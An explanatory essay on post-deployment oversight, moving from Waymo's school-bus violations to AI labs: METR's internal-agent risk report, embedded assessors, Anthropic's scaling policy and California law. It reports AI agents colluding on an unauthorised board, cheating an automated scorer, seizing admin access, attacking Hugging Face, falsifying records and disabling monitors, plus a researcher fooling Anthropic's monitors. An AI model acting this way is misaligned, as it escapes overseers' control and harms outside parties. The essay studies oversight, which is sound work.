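American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation that October (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The public evidence came from a video and from schools rather than from Waymo's monitoring, although the company may have seen the problem in its own data.

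A fault in Waymo's driverless cars could make them slow or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles (Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo could complete the fix before the formal recall began because it was a software change.

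The fix does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, having found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix (Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). This does not show that violations became more frequent per mile, because Waymo's fleet was growing quickly and more people were looking for them. But a successful fix should have left few violations.

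Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Later updates may have solved the problem, but schools also close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if someone catches the violation. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate.

Waymo's crash statistics could look excellent even while its cars were passing stopped school buses, because passing a bus when no child is crossing adds to the miles driven but not to the number of crashes.

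### Indicators that give earlier warning

Safety engineers try to catch such problems with *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator tests a claim in the company's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats a breach of an indicator's limit as a sign that the argument may need updating, ideally before anyone faces an unreasonable risk.

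Suppose a safety case claims that cars wrongly pass a stopped school bus in no more than one encounter in 1,000. If the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week, the company should expect no more than two failures a week on average. Eight or more would happen by chance in only about one week in 900, so if the company saw eight, it could restrict its cars near schools without waiting for a child to be hurt.

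Engineers can also use the count to revise their confidence in the claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how Denney and colleagues do this with Bayesian statistics, using new observations to adjust an earlier estimate. If the company's earlier evidence was equivalent to 10 failures in 10,000 encounters, eight more in 2,000 would raise the estimate to 18 in 12,000, or 1.5 per 1,000. That estimate may be too low if a new software version caused the eight failures, because the earlier encounters tested a different system. The company should then give the old evidence less weight.

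An indicator also depends on what the car can detect. If the software does not recognise a bus, the car may not record that it passed one. Companies therefore need outside information, such as footage from the buses' own cameras, and a quick way for schools to report violations.

### Britain's planned rules

Britain plans to regulate traffic offences by driverless cars as well as crashes. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created the legal framework, and the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence, explains how a scheme to regulate vehicles in use might work. Two existing agencies would probably do most of the work, checking that vehicles still met the conditions of their authorisation and investigating collisions and offences such as speeding or passing a red light. Evidence could come from companies, police, cameras and members of the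 public.

The regulators could order a company to fix a problem or compensate people, and could fine it. They could also change, withdraw or suspend a vehicle's authorisation, including temporarily while they investigated. The government expects each company to name a senior person responsible for providing full and accurate safety information. It would be a crime to provide false safety information or to withhold information that the rules require. A company that behaved as Cruise did could therefore be prosecuted, and managers who consented to the offence could go to prison.

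Driverless vehicles will have to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the transport secretary must publish a report on the fleet each year. In its June 2026 consultation, the government decided against a numerical safety target because too few driverless cars operate in Britain to measure performance against one, and because collision figures are a "lagging metric", available only after a vehicle has been authorised. RAND's 2016 argument still applies to Britain, which is starting from almost no driverless miles.

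Most of this is still a plan. The government launched a pilot programme in May 2026 (Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self driving vehicles* (2026)), but much of the Act still depended on further legislation that summer (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026)). Some practical questions are also open. In the call for evidence, the government asked how a company might work out that one of its cars had committed an offence.

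## How do AI developers oversee models before and after release?

An AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company that built it, because staff work with it, it may run as an agent on the company's computers, and outsiders may want to steal it. In January 2025, METR argued that a check at public release comes too late for all three dangers.

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model even if the company never releases it. A company can withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, but it cannot retrieve a stolen copy, so METR considers training much harder to reverse than release. Employees could also secretly misuse a very capable model long before any launch review. An agent with goals its developers did not intend could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it.

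METR pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens need strong security long before they have a product. It wanted AI developers to forecast what their models would be able to do, test them before staff used them widely, guard the weights and monitor internal use. It also wanted them to disclose how they made these decisions and to protect whistleblowers better. Its argument about agents rested on what they might do, because it had no recorded incident to cite.

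### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It covers companies rather than individual models, so METR can repeat the assessment at regular intervals without waiting for a model launch.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text those models write while reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts could be published, METR wrote the public report.

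METR mainly asked whether the agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It considered which harmful actions the agents were able to take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards (opportunity). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

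A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its safeguards by playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. According to METR's progress report (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found that such written evidence is becoming less reliable.

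METR is unusually frank about the weaknesses of its pilot. Any company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It admits that its need for good working relationships affected these choices.

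The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. The compromises probably made the report more favorable to the companies. This makes its main conclusion more believable, because the companies would not have welcomed a finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

About seven weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

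OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and the agents worked together to find ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

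About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a review at public release would never have covered it. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was going through its release reviews at about the same time. METR (2026) published an evaluation of Sol on 26 June, and OpenAI published its safety report for the launch, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July. The report describes Sol's safeguards for the public, but OpenAI had deliberately switched some of them off for the hacking test.

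| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system |
| 8 July | An agent set up the main message board |
| 9 July | OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6 |
| 11 July | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July | The attack slowed as many agents' runs ended and they found little of use |
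| 21 July | OpenAI announced the incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. This is clearly true of the research model, but METR's proposal to test models earlier would not have been enough either, because the agents did the damage during a test. A dangerous test needs its own live controls, including limits on what the agents can reach and someone who can stop them.

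Agents gained administrator access 12 days before one of them set up the main message board. The dates suggest that if OpenAI had required another review after any unauthorised access, and had noticed the access promptly, staff would have had time to reconsider the next round of tests. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs would work, because those questions were outside the agreed scope.

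Their investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could redact non-public information. They spent six days on site and had to analyse more than 1,000 very long transcripts using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records, although every case the investigators found was a small test. According to The Decoder's summary of METR's views, a fuller investigation into causes could take weeks or months.

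According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its report that the models had bypassed controls on internet access and compromised parts of its research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, though each company may have been referring to its own customers. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

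California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after the Hugging Face hack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company and impose financial penalties. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

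Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it contains models during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI has also said that its largest planned run of one kind of training remains on hold while smaller runs continue. This hold is an operational control during training, a stage that a release review does not cover.

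### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has been rewriting its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023, partly because test results were no longer clear enough. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to having stronger security and safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons.

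Such a promise works best when a test can show that a model is safely below the level. In February 2026, Anthropic said in its policy's version history that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached one of the levels, which concerned AI that could take over AI research. It also said that its assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

Version 3.0 took effect later that month. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that tries to quantify the risk from all its deployed models, rather than relying mainly on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 required an extra assessment between reports if Anthropic released a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. Version 3.3, dated 26 May 2026, refined the rules for these extra assessments.

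Outside experts must review a Risk Report in some circumstances. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust some control over these reviews. The trust can request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board and that its trustees are barred from directly holding company stock. The trust's review powers do not allow it to stop a model's training or release, though its ability to replace directors may give it influence over those decisions.

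Critics argue that the rewrite weakened Anthropic's firm commitments. Anthropic had previously promised to have certain safeguards ready before it went further, whereas a company that only has to report on its risks could describe a serious one and carry on. The version history gives the critics some support. After Anthropic finished one set of tests three days late in 2024, it raised the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, the kind of people METR had worried about four months earlier.

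The change has some advantages too. A firm promise based on an unreliable test may give little protection, and a regular report can cover models and risks that nobody anticipated when writing the thresholds. Anthropic also says it can still pause development where the policy does not require it. But this does not commit the company to pausing, and a deadline for publishing a report does not replace a rule about what to do if the report is alarming.

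The outside reviews so far give some idea of how much the reports can be trusted. In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the review. A review that can get a company to change its argument does more than check that the company filed a report on time.

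METR was more persuaded by the August report, but not completely. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, about 16 weeks after the date it concerned. A warning threshold is of limited use if outsiders have to wait that long to learn that a model may have crossed it. Anthropic can act much sooner on its own monitoring, but that again relies on the company to judge itself.

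The terms of review have also varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That reflects well on Anthropic's conduct here, but a company with a veto would be most tempted to use it on a review that went badly.

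### Assessors inside the companies

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company. In most earlier reviews, outsiders saw a nearly finished model only briefly and knew little about how the company used it. Embedded assessors address this problem. After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such assessors in.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like" and compares the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside a bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six people have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto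 the evaluators' findings but can require certain redactions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Apollo Research will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will study OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

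The table's terms for the first arrangement come from Anthropic, Boero and EconoTimes. The terms for the other two come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's quotations from Apollo and OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
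| Team and length | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, with limits on using what staff say | Its own report, but no results about internal-only models |
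| Redaction | Anthropic can require certain redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public material; a board committee gets the full report |

OpenAI gives outside assessors much less access than its employees have, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no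 standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. This rule should prevent a careless remark from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that staff might not want to put in writing.

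The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most serious restriction. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was internal-only. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI and the board's safety committee, but not the public. Some secrecy is justified because details about an unreleased model could help competitors or attackers. Letting assessors publicly report the danger without the technical details would address most of that concern.

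Giving evaluators more access does not guarantee that readers will see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers' work. METR could disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing. But it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust that METR chose a sensible one.

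OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is normal practice for security flaws, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. A long delay would be harder to justify if the assessors found that the company was still running a dangerous test.

A bank cannot send its examiners away, because the law gives them a right to be there, but no American law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its assessors. Apollo and Transluce will need OpenAI's agreement to continue after their pilots end on schedule, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027. METR could stop working with Anthropic and explain why, much as Axon's ethics board did with Axon, and the threat might influence Anthropic because it has publicly promised independent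 review.

These assessors also cannot order a company to stop using a model, so someone inside the company has to act on what they find. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Assessors need something definite to check, and a safety case like those for driverless cars would give them that. OpenAI has begun writing safety cases for its training, and Transluce will see some of the documents. To be useful for continuous oversight, a safety case has to set out what would prove it wrong and what the company would do if that happened.

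One claim that Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted "subversion", or undermining the controls on themselves or their successors, during internal use. Suppose a company makes this claim after its monitors have checked a million internal agent sessions and found no attempt. This result is useful only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt. To test this, staff stage 300 attempts, and the monitors catch them all. By the rule of three, the monitors probably miss no more than one in 100 attempts like these.

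The company then moves to a new model and repeats the exercise, and the monitors catch only 240 of the 300 staged attempts, missing one in five. They have still recorded no real attempts, but that is now much weaker evidence that there were none. The company should update the safety case the same day, even though it has detected no misbehavior.

Three kinds of evidence should lead to different actions:

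- One confirmed attempt would overturn the claim. The company should suspend the agents involved and find out whether others had tried the same thing.
- A detection rate below 95% on staged attempts would remove much of the support for the claim. The company could cut the agents' permissions until it had better monitors.
- Evidence that agents can interfere with the monitors would make the clean record unreliable. According to Boone's report on the California lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

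The 95% figure is invented. Staged attempts may be easier to spot than real ones, and a model that recognises a staged test may behave differently in it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, describes a more basic difficulty in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the science of losing control of AI is still young and that companies do not make structured, standard claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. She therefore worries about asking evaluators to "verify" safety before anyone has agreed what that would involve. A safety case can make a weak argument easier to see, but it cannot replace measurements that nobody knows how to take.

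### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns a few of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's oversight. They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use for the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

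Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after they discover it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. Bonta brought his case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

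SB 53 therefore gives the state some information about models before release, but it does not put an inspector inside the company. Of the three main proposals in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act clearly would. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The other two, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
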